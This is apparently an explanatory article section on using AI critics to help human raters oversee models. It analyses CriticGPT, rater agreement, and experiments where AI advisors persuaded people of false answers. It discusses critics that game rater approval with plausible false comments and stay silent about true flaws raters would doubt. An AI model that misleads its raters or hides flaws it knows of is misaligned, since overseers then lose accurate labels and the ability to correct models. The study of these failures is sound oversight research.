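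Some of this gain comes from combining several people's work. A critique of critiques takes about five times the effort of a single answer, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among five answers. In mathematics the vote was right 82% of the time, well below the 91% for critiques of critiques. On questions from a civil service exam, the vote reached 84% and the critiques of critiques 86%, a difference of less than two questions out of 64.

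The benefit was less consistent when AI models wrote the answers and critiques that people judged. People were more accurate with critiques than when they answered alone, but a third level of criticism lowered their accuracy by about 2 to 5 points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 8 in the other. Wen and colleagues did not train any critic to win approval, so their results bear on whether critiques of honest work are easier to judge, not on whether they remain so after a critic has learned what raters believe.

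Bowkis and colleagues doubt that breaking up an evaluation removes the need for difficult judgments. In AI safety research, one part may be deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another, and experts may disagree about that too. They accept that the method is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far that holds for safety research. Irving, who helped introduce the complexity analogy, co-wrote the paper.

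### Shared blind spots

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticize them. They expected that any information the model had about its mistakes when answering would also be available to it when criticizing. This is an advantage over a weaker critic, which might not understand the answer at all. A critic built from the same model may also recognize mistakes peculiar to AI. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a file scheming_test.py and so reveals the purpose of a test to the model under test. Human reviewers might not look for such a mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

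The disadvantage is that whatever the model doesn't know is also missing from its critiques. In the example with 100 answers, raters catch 12 of the 30 flawed answers on their own and miss 18. Suppose a critic can point out the flaw in 15 of the 30, and raters always recognize a flaw once they see it. If 9 of those 15 are answers that raters would have missed, they now miss only 9. If the critic instead finds the 12 flaws that raters already catch and only 3 others, they still miss 15, so it helps them a third as much despite finding the same number of flaws.

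Wen and colleagues measured how well models recover from their own wrong answers, using questions that a model sometimes answered correctly but got wrong at least 30% of the time. The model received two answers, criticized them and gave a final answer. When one of the two was right, Qwen2.5 14B finished with the right answer 55.5% of the time and Gemma2 9B 42.3%. When both were wrong, Qwen succeeded only 1.1% of the time and Gemma 13.6%. More levels of criticism did not help, and Gemma's success rate fell to 4.8% and then 2.7%.

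Both models are small by current standards, and pointing out a flaw is easier than also having to find the right answer. Still, the results suggest that a model acting as a critic may accept a mistake for the same reasons it made the mistake.

Using the same raters for answers and critiques adds to the overlap. If the people who rank critiques don't know what `abspath` does, a critic can't earn much approval by explaining a subtle problem with it, and the same people will overlook the problem when they judge answers. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents trained against one reward model inherit its systematic biases, and that human reviewers share biases too. They imagine ten research papers that all seem to show a new AI system is safe. If the papers depend on the same mistaken assumption, they offer much less reassurance than ten independent results would. A rater who sees the answer model,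 the critic and a second critic agree may similarly overestimate the evidence.

Developers could use a critic built on a different base model, or have different people rate the critiques. Either change helps only to the extent that the new critic or raters find flaws that the old ones missed. To measure this, developers need answers whose flaws they already know, because a flaw that the answer model, the critic and the raters all miss does not show up in the labels.

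## Can raters tell a valid critique from a misleading one?

Saunders and colleagues ran an early, direct test of whether a critic helps raters, using answers they had created with known flaws. The task was to summarize what a text says about a topic. For each question they used three summaries: one from the model, one that a rater wrote honestly, and one in which the same rater hid a flaw. The flaw could be a detail that contradicts the text or an important omission. One misleading summary said that soldiers came to take Yafa's mother in the winter of 1990, but in the text they took her father.

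Other raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary and scored the summary from 1 to 7. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed, and could click any critique to adopt it as their own. Saunders and colleagues chose long texts, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, to give the critiques more chance to help.

Raters saw a helpfulness score beside each critique. This score was predicted approval (Â in the earlier notation), the model's estimate of the chance that a rater would call the critique valid and helpful. The critic claimed to find a flaw in every summary, even a perfect one, so the presence of critiques didn't indicate that anything was wrong.

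Raters who saw the critiques found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for raters who didn't, and gave lower scores. They took most of their objections from the model's list and edited only 15.3% of those they took. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though raters also reported more major and critical ones. In an earlier trial, raters recorded an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, so they apparently left most of the suggestions unused.

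### The check against planted flaws

Raters might have believed misleading critiques. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues asked the raters who had written the misleading summaries, and had described the flaw they planted, to review the other raters' objections. They checked whether any objection covered the planted flaw and judged whether the rest were valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
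|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. If the critiques had only misled raters into raising false objections, detection would have stayed near 27% and the valid share would have dropped.

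Although the share of objections that were invalid stayed about the same, raters made more invalid objections when they had critiques because they made more objections overall. The figures imply about 0.39 invalid objections per summary with critiques and 0.23 without.

An invalid objection could make the label of a sound summary wrong, but it matters little for a misleading summary, which deserves a low score anyway. The check can't show how often sound summaries are mislabeled, because every summary in it had a planted flaw. In the earlier example with 100 answers, it would measure the flawed answers caught but not the sound answers rejected. With help, raters criticized another 24 in every hundred of the model's own summaries, and we can't tell from the check how many of those were sound.

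Raters still missed 55% of the planted flaws, and this result is also ambiguous. The critic may have failed to mention the flaw (Saunders and colleagues measured separately whether a model recognizes flaws it does not explain), or the rater may have dismissed the critic's comment about it.

A more serious limit is that the critic learned by imitation. Its invalid critiques were accidental, and its training did not favour the ones that raters tend to believe. The 71% is therefore best read as a starting value that training on approval could raise or lower.

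Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more demanding measure. They asked raters to compare summaries and treated the combined judgment of five unaided raters as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques made a small difference that was within the noise. The researchers dropped the design because it needed too much labelling. Even a clear improvement would have been inconclusive, because this standard counts a rater as wrong when a critique corrects a mistake that most unaided raters share.

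### Agreement between raters

Saunders and colleagues asked raters which of two critiques was more helpful and which of two answers was better. Raters agreed about 75% of the time on both questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose each rater is right with probability p and raters err independently. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 75% when p is about 0.85. On this reading, a rater prefers the worse critique about one time in seven, and prefers the worse answer just as often.

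Some of the disagreement may be about importance rather than validity. When both critiques are true, the rater has to decide which flaw matters more, and people can reasonably differ. For one summary about human rights, all five of the critic's comments concerned the word "principals", which should have been "principles". A rater marked the three comments with the right correction as helpful and rejected the two that proposed adding a letter. But two raters asked to rank the three correct comments would probably have agreed only by chance.

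Agreement also depends on how much work a judgment takes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether an output refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

High agreement among raters would not show that they are right either, because raters also agree when they share a mistake. Suppose each rater independently judges 85% of ordinary pairs of critiques correctly. If training then puts a false claim that every rater believes into half of the pairs, agreement rises from 75% to 87%, while accuracy falls from 85% to 43%. A developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that the critiques had become easier to judge.

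### Opinions and checkable flaws

Much of the research on persuasive AI concerns opinions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite experiments in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert consultants and debaters. Such experiments show that a model can change people's minds, but they cannot show whether the change was a mistake, because there is no correct opinion to compare it with.

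Jones and colleagues instead asked participants 30 two-choice questions with correct answers, covering physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered without looking anything up and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and was allowed to say false things.

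In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

| Participant's own answer | Learned the correct answers? | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
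|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The unsure participants were 251 students in two experiments, and the final advice was true for about half of them. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of them would have switched by chance. The confident participants were 203 students in a third experiment. For them the final advice was always false, and only about 3% would have switched by chance.

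Participants who did not learn the correct answers trusted an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times (38% and 48%, a difference within the noise). Raters who judge critiques are usually in this position, because nobody tells them afterwards whether the critique was true. Developers could tell them in cases where the answer contains a reference flaw, meaning one known in advance.

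Average confidence in the advisor's answer rose by as much as 48 points, compared with 5 to 15 points in similar studies, many of them about policy or ethics. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may defer more readily on factual questions, and that an advisor who always disagrees has more opportunity to change minds. A critic also makes factual claims and always argues against the answer it reviews.

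Much of the persuasive effect came from the advisor's arguments. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only a one-line hint giving the advisor's answer without reasons switched answers on the final question, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. A false comment from a critic may therefore do more harm than a false alarm from a discriminator, a model that marks an answer as flawed without explaining why.

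Raters have an important advantage over these participants because they can usually see the text or code needed to check a critique. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how raters treat claims they do not check than of how well they check claims.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the advisor persuaded more people when its assigned answer was true. For a fair comparison, they pooled conversations in which the truth of the answer did not depend on the advisor's record. Language models persuaded people 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones.

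The advantage grew with participants' confidence in their own answers, from about 1 point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of it came from confident participants who were right and resisted false advice. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Bare hints showed no advantage for truth. Participants without feedback followed 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones.

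The pooled analysis was exploratory, but Jones and colleagues preregistered the test in their fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

These success rates roughly estimate a_T and a_F, the chances that a rater approves a true or false claim without checking it in the earlier model of checking. The two were about equal for unsure participants, and a_T was higher for confident ones. A false critique earns more approval only if a_F is higher than a_T, so these results give no reason to expect training to favour ordinary false claims.

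However, a critic can raise any objection, whereas the advisor had to defend the answer it was assigned, and the most convincing objection may be false. Raters also need a critic most when they are unsure about an answer, which is where truth had the smallest advantage.

Choosing knowledgeable raters may help less than expected. Participants who reported more expertise in a subject were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Few participants claimed advanced knowledge, though, so this result may not apply to real experts. Participants who scored higher on a measure of enjoying effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation.

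### Saying "I don't know"

A rater who cannot tell whether a comment is true could decline to judge it. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do this, according to Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice was rarely sensible.

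In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as a critic's comments would. Without advice, participants declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% when they had it. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, they declined 39% without advice and 7% with it.

An earlier experiment in the series also measured confidence. Without money at stake, access to advice lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When participants could gain or lose money, those with access to advice asked for it somewhat less often and got 17% of answers right, compared with 33% for those without access.

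When a false comment moves a rater from "I don't know" to a confident wrong verdict, it harms the developer's data by adding a wrong label where there would have been a gap. But Marcoccia and colleagues designed the advice to be wrong, and their participants could not watch the films, so the effect should be smaller when raters can check the source and the critic is usually right.

### Assertive wording

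The experiments on advice mostly varied what the advisor claimed or whether people saw the advice. Hosking and colleagues had earlier varied the wording and found, as described above, that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. They also had separate groups rate the assertiveness and the quality of 1,500 outputs, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation could arise because people give higher marks to assertive text or because good text strikes them as assertive.

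Another of their tests suggests that raters' overall impression of a text affects how they judge its parts. They showed crowdworkers outputs that a model had written for a different request. These were off topic but no more likely to contain false statements. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions were to judge facts without regard to the request. A rater who likes a critique overall may likewise be lenient towards a false claim in it.

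Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores by a different method. The models differ in other ways too, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If RLHF does make text more assertive than its quality warrants, it would make a critic's false comments harder to catch, even if they did not become more frequent.

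### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

How well raters judge AI assistance also depends on what it includes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which raters used different kinds of AI assistance to fact-check AI-written sentences. Raters relied too much on assistance that included a verdict and a confidence score, but not on assistance that provided only search results and selected evidence.

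By this standard, Saunders and colleagues gave their raters leading help, because every critique asserted a flaw and came with a score. A critic cannot avoid asserting flaws, but developers can hide the score and have the critic quote the evidence. When Saunders and colleagues added quotations from the text or the summary to each critique, raters found no more flaws but saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest strings of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. In their earlier trial, raters spent about six minutes on each summary, so saving a minute could let them check comments they would otherwise have judged by their wording.

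## What did a critic trained on raters' scores learn?

CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024, is the closest published case of a critic trained on raters' approval. McAleese and colleagues built it from a GPT-4-family model. It read short pieces of Python and could not look at other files. By late 2025 OpenAI had a code reviewer that could search a whole repository and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The number of bugs CriticGPT caught therefore matters less today than what its training rewarded and how that changed its critiques.

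### From a planted bug to a reward

The training data started as programming questions people had asked ChatGPT and its answers. A contractor edited an answer to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. It also replaced the critic twice with a newer one, and many of the bugs were therefore ones that an early version of CriticGPT had missed.

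The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors typically scored their own critique higher than independent raters did. The human critiques were much shorter, averaging 126 tokens (word fragments) against 310 for the models' critiques. Training on these rankings may therefore have led the reward model to give higher scores to short critiques about a single bug.

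Besides these rankings, McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their computing budget allowed, so its scores partly reflected raters' preferences about answers rather than critiques. They then trained the critic to produce critiques that the reward model scored highly, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). This reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model.

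### Why plant bugs?

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons, besides the difficulty of validating obscure claims, for not simply collecting rankings on unmodified answers. Preferences between critiques partly reflect style, so they may overstate how good a critic is. Contractors may not notice when a critique leaves out something important. Many answers also have no severe flaw, so the critic can learn little from them.

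A planted bug also gives raters a fact to agree on. Of the individual questions on the rating form, contractors agreed most about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug, and less about whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

Contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified answers, and critics trained only on those rankings performed worse. GPT-4 judged their performance by answering the questions that contractors normally answered. The results were so poor, on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, that the researchers did not report a human evaluation. They suspect that the contractors' disagreements produced a worse reward model, but the shortage of severe flaws in unmodified answers could also be the cause. Either way, CriticGPT's success is weak evidence about how critics trained on approval alone would perform, because part of its training signal came from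 known flaws.

It is unclear how much of the training data came from answers with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues describe them as the large majority. But dividing the token totals they report by the average lengths gives roughly 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones. The same calculation gives about 22,000 model-written critiques of the answers with planted bugs and 23,000 of the unmodified ones. If those counts match the reward model's training data, about half of the critiques concerned answers with no reference flaw.

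### A search that pays for extra comments

In most of the reported results, "CriticGPT" means the trained critic combined with a search that McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote a passage of the answer and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four different critiques.
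2. The reward model scores the critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program inserts the marker again at the end of each, so the critic has to comment on another passage. It writes four continuations of each critique.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds, which yields 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, it selects the critique with the highest value of

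s + λh

where s is the reward model's score, h is the number of highlighted passages and λ is a bonus that the developer sets.

Suppose the best critique with two highlights scores 1.9, the best with four scores 1.5 and the best with five scores 0.9. With no bonus, the search picks the one with two highlights. At λ = 0.3 the totals are 2.5, 2.7 and 2.4, so it picks the one with four, and at λ = 0.7 it picks the one with five. In effect, λ is the most predicted approval the developer will give up for one more highlight.

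True and false comments earn the same bonus. The inserted marker also makes the critic raise another objection even when it would otherwise have stopped. Only the reward model's score can count against false comments, and only against the kinds that raters had marked down.

McAleese and colleagues chose four values of λ, for which critiques averaged about two, three, four and five highlights. They used the setting that averaged four unless they stated otherwise. The same search with ChatGPT as the critic gave averages of four, five, six and seven. Training had therefore made the critic more concise, as OpenAI's instructions to contractors intended. This counts against the worry that a critic rewarded for approval will pad its critiques until something in them looks right.

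### What contractors preferred

The evaluation used two sets of code, one with planted bugs and one with bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers. An earlier rater had marked down and clearly described each naturally occurring bug. Contractors saw the description of the bug while they compared critiques, but didn't know who or what had written them.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted, but the preferences were weaker for naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to catch as many.

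| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | First preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs. contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT vs. contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT vs. ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The intervals cover about one standard error on each side. A conventional 95% interval for the first row would run from roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is clearly real. The bugs in this set were natural, but a person had already noticed every one, and they were easier and less severe on average than the planted bugs. The results therefore do not measure how well the critic finds natural flaws that raters overlook, which is what it was built to do.

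Contractors found fewer bugs even though they could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to contractors making fewer comments, and next to their sometimes lacking the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. The raters who judged the critiques came from the same pool, so a rater might not have known enough to refute a false comment about an unfamiliar library.

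### Who counted the invented problems?

CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than ChatGPT's, but many more than critiques written by people. McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high" and show the rates only in charts.

Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, even though they found more false or trivial comments in CriticGPT's. That preference may be reasonable, since catching a serious bug can be worth a false alarm. But it shows that raters can give a higher overall score to a critic that makes more false claims than a person does, even when they recognize the claims as false.

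The table above similarly suggests that greater accuracy did not bring more approval. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments produced critiques with fewer hallucinated flaws than CriticGPT alone. Yet contractors preferred these team critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, against 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a difference within the noise. Under the usual statistical model of such comparisons, these figures imply that contractors would prefer CriticGPT's critiques to the team's about 52% of the time.

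The count of hallucinated flaws relies on contractors' judgments of whether a critique contains at least one fake problem, so it misses any false comment that the contractor believes. This weakness matters more for the question of persuasion, because the drop from ChatGPT to CriticGPT could mean that the critic made fewer false claims or that its remaining false claims were harder to recognize. The first explanation seems likely to account for much of the drop, because CriticGPT also made fewer comments, but only a check by better-informed people could show how much.

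Detection of planted bugs is a more reliable measure because the raters knew which bug to look for. But it only measures whether the critique mentions that bug, not whether its other comments are true.

The human-critic teams give some evidence about false comments that people fail to remove. Contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often kept comments unchanged or removed them, and more rarely added or reworded any. The finished critiques contained fewer hallucinated flaws than CriticGPT's own but more than those of contractors working alone. Presumably the contractors deleted some of CriticGPT's false comments and left in others, which their colleagues later recognized as false. The contractors could run the code and look things up. A rater with less time would probably leave in more false comments.

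### Catching more by claiming more

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They compare this to the trade-off between precision (the share of a critic's claims that are true) and recall (the share of real flaws it finds).

The trade-off arises because a critic normally has high confidence in some comments, while others are closer to guesses. The table below uses invented numbers for a critic that makes five comments, in order of decreasing confidence, with probabilities of being true of 80%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 20%. The last two columns add 1 for each accepted true comment and subtract 1 for each accepted false one, assuming that raters accept all the true comments.

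| Comments made | Expected true | Expected false | Net gain if raters accept half the false ones | Net gain if raters accept all the false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.65 | 1.03 | −0.30 |

If raters reject every false comment, the critic should make all five comments. If they accept half of the false ones, it should stop at three, and if they accept all of them, at two. A developer therefore can't choose the best setting of λ without knowing how often raters believe false comments. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would be best for an RLHF system.

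Without the search, the critic trained with reinforcement learning made more precise comments than ChatGPT. But it could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The search moved the critic the other way along this trade-off, making its critiques longer and more comprehensive. Because ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues also trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of computation to CriticGPT. The trained critic had higher precision and higher recall than that version on naturally occurring bugs, so the training did more than reduce the number of comments it made.

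Teams of humans and critic models balanced comprehensiveness against spurious comments better than any setting of the models alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer spurious comments.

Later work has kept the trade-off but reported it differently. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that the CriticGPT results are preferences or comparisons between critiques. It reports a false-positive rate with every recall figure for its own code auditors, and it establishes ground truth by running the code. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in OpenAI's later reviewer so that developers would trust its comments.

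### Two published critiques

The /safedir function discussed earlier comes from one of the samples that McAleese and colleagues published. CriticGPT exaggerated another minor issue there besides the read mode. The function handles unexpected errors by printing a message and returning nothing, and the critic warned that this risked "undefined behavior or security risks".

Catching every error in this way is poor practice, because the calling program may continue without the file and fail later. But the function's behaviour is well defined, and whether the message helps an attacker depends on who can see the program's output. The comment on the read mode even includes a warning against opening files "without a specific mode", although the code specifies one. The critique ends with "these issues must be addressed", which puts a flaw in the security check on the same level as two minor complaints,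 so a rater in a hurry might count three security problems.

In another sample, a person had written two functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. Shortened and with the variables renamed, the encrypting function works like this:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(message, key):
    box = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = box.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return ciphertext, box.nonce
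```

The decrypting function takes the ciphertext, the key and the nonce (a value generated afresh for each message) and recovers the text.

CriticGPT correctly flagged that the code throws away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The underscore in `ciphertext, _` discards the tag, which is a serious flaw because the decrypting function will then accept an altered message.

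The critic also flagged the first line. Its comment was that `Cryptodome` is the preferred name for importing the library pycryptodome, and that importing it as `Crypto` risks a clash with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment in this sample is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify it. The import comment is the more likely candidate, because the standard pycryptodome package does install under the name `Crypto`, and a separate package, pycryptodomex, uses `Cryptodome`. A clash is still possible if someone has also installed pycrypto, so the comment is only partly wrong.

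Running the code would not expose the mistake, since the import works. A rater would have to look up how the library is packaged, and might see little reason to do so after confirming the more important comment about the tag. If the rater scores the critique as a whole, the true comment raises the score, and reinforcement learning then makes the false comment more likely along with the true one.

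### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic, without the search, on a large number of ChatGPT training examples that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critique claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated an answer marked as flawless that poorly only 6% of the time.

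These percentages have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the replication was not limited to such answers. If the critic flagged half of all flawless answers, the downgrades would amount to 12% of all flawless answers. If it flagged a quarter, they would amount to 6%, which is no more than raters would downgrade on a second look without a critic. In that case, the critic would still save raters work by showing them where to look.

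The rate may be higher because the critic selects answers that are more likely to be bad, because its comments help contractors see real flaws, or because its comments persuade them of flaws that are not there. Contractors would need to review the same flagged answers without the critiques to separate the first cause from the other two. Someone better informed would need to check the downgrades to determine whether the critiques pointed out real flaws or persuaded contractors of false ones.

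In the other 76% of cases, the critic claimed a problem but the contractor did not substantially lower the rating. The contractors evidently did not defer to every objection, though some of the claims they discounted may have been true.

When McAleese and colleagues gave priority to answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highly, contractors were more likely to find a problem and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. High predicted approval was therefore some indication that a critique was valid, at least as contractors judged it. The critic had been optimized to a fixed extent, and this relationship could weaken under stronger optimization.

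### Competition code

In the experiment mentioned earlier, contractors tried to tell a passing solution from a failing one on programming competition problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. They had twenty minutes for each pair, and critiques did not help them significantly.

The critic was an early GPT-4-sized version without the search, and it wrote only one critique per solution. The researchers sampled a large number of ChatGPT solutions to find problems on which contractors struggled to tell the solutions apart. They suspect that the critic failed because far more computation went into producing the solutions than into criticizing them. A stronger critic, or one that wrote many critiques per solution, might have done better.

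This is nevertheless the only experiment in the paper that compares contractors' verdicts on answers with a ground truth that does not depend on any rater. The other results show that critics find bugs and that contractors like their critiques, but not that the critiques lead to better labels. When McAleese and colleagues measured the labels directly, they found no clear improvement and no sign that the critiques made contractors less accurate.

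### What later work adds

To learn whether more training on approval makes a critic less truthful, researchers would have to vary the amount of training and separately check the truth of the critiques at each stage. No published study appears to have done this. Gao and colleagues varied how strongly they optimized answer models, but they measured quality with a synthetic gold model. Researchers could run a similar experiment with critics by saving copies at increasing distances from the starting model and having experts verify a sample of claims from each.

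The nearest evidence comes from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, which rewarded critics according to whether another model improved its answer after reading the critique. It compared them with critics trained on a language model's preferences between critiques, a form of approval. Human evaluators then judged the critiques of 200 answers. The table shows how much more often they preferred the study's critic than each alternative. The right-hand column shows the same comparison for the revised answers.

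| Alternative critic | Margin on critiques | Margin on revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Same model, without critic training | 31.0 points | 22.5 points |
| Larger model, without critic training | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

Training on preferences between critiques made the critic's critiques much better liked, without a matching rise in their usefulness. The trained critic lost by a smaller margin than either untrained model, but the answers revised with its help were about as far behind as the others. In code, its critiques trailed by 27.5 points and the revisions by 52.5, though each task had only 40 answers.

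The better-liked critiques may still have been correct, because a small, fairly weak model made the revisions and may have failed to act on valid comments. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens. Given the same critiques, larger models improved their answers more. Larger critics wrote critiques that an AI judge rated more highly, but when the reviser stayed the same, the revisions did not reliably improve.

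Kim and colleagues also compared rewards directly. On a writing benchmark where answers started at 72.3 points, revising without a critique added 0.97 points. Revising with a critic rewarded for how good its critiques looked to an AI judge added 1.90 points. The gain was 2.11 points when the critic was rewarded for the quality of the revision, and 2.78 when it was rewarded for pointing out a real weakness that the revision then fixed. The approval reward therefore helped, but less than the other two. Both studies optimized each critic to only one strength and used AI approval, so neither shows what would happen with stronger optimization or human raters.

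A system on the social network X uses approval as a target on a much larger scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that proposes notes to correct or add context to misleading posts. Users rate the notes, and X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The AI writer uses two models to write up to three drafts each. Another model, trained to predict users' verdicts, scores the drafts, and the system keeps the highest-scoring draft from each writing model. It later deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that users approved.

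Those figures measure approval, so they don't show whether the notes were also more accurate. X's rule should filter out false claims that appeal to only one side, but it is less likely to catch those that both sides find plausible. CriticGPT's contractors likewise could not have recorded a false claim as a hallucination if they found it plausible.

### The comparison that OpenAI did not make

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was beginning to bring similar critics into its labelling process. McAleese and colleagues had not compared answer models trained with and without the critic's help, which they considered the ideal comparison. To find the right balance between missed bugs and false claims, they would have needed to repeat all the labelling and training at each setting of the critic.

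CriticGPT's comment on error handling shows how a critic could introduce the new, consistent biases that researchers have warned about. If the critic criticized every function that catches all errors, and raters usually believed it, the answer model would learn to avoid the practice even where it is harmless. The problem would become visible only if somebody trained another answer model on labels from raters working without the critic and had experts compare the two models' code.

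## Will the critic stay silent about flaws it cannot easily explain?

Training on approval can reward false comments that raters believe. It can also discourage true comments that raters don't believe.

Suppose raters judge each comment separately. An accepted comment earns the critic 1 point, a rejected one costs it k points, and silence earns nothing. If raters accept a comment with probability p, making it earns on average

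p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). At k = 1 the threshold is 50%. Now take a serious flaw that is hard to explain, so that raters would accept a comment about it only 30% of the time. The comment earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and training teaches the critic to leave it out. This happens even if the critic is certain of the flaw, because the reward depends only on how raters react. A false comment that raters accept 60% of the time earns 0.2 and survives.

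Developers penalize rejected comments to discourage hallucinated flaws, but in this example no value of the penalty k leads the critic to make the true comment and drop the false one. The critic drops both at k = 3, where the threshold is 75%, and makes both at k = 0.25, where it is 20%. A larger reward for serious flaws helps somewhat. If accepted comments about serious flaws earn 3 points, their threshold at k = 1 falls to 25%, but the critic then has an incentive to describe every flaw as serious.

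Penalizing omissions also helps. If staying silent about a flaw loses the critic 0.5 points on average, it does better to make a comment that earns −0.4. OpenAI's contractors would almost certainly notice if the critic left out a bug they had planted themselves, but for any other flaw, the critic is penalized for silence only if the rater knows about the flaw without its help.

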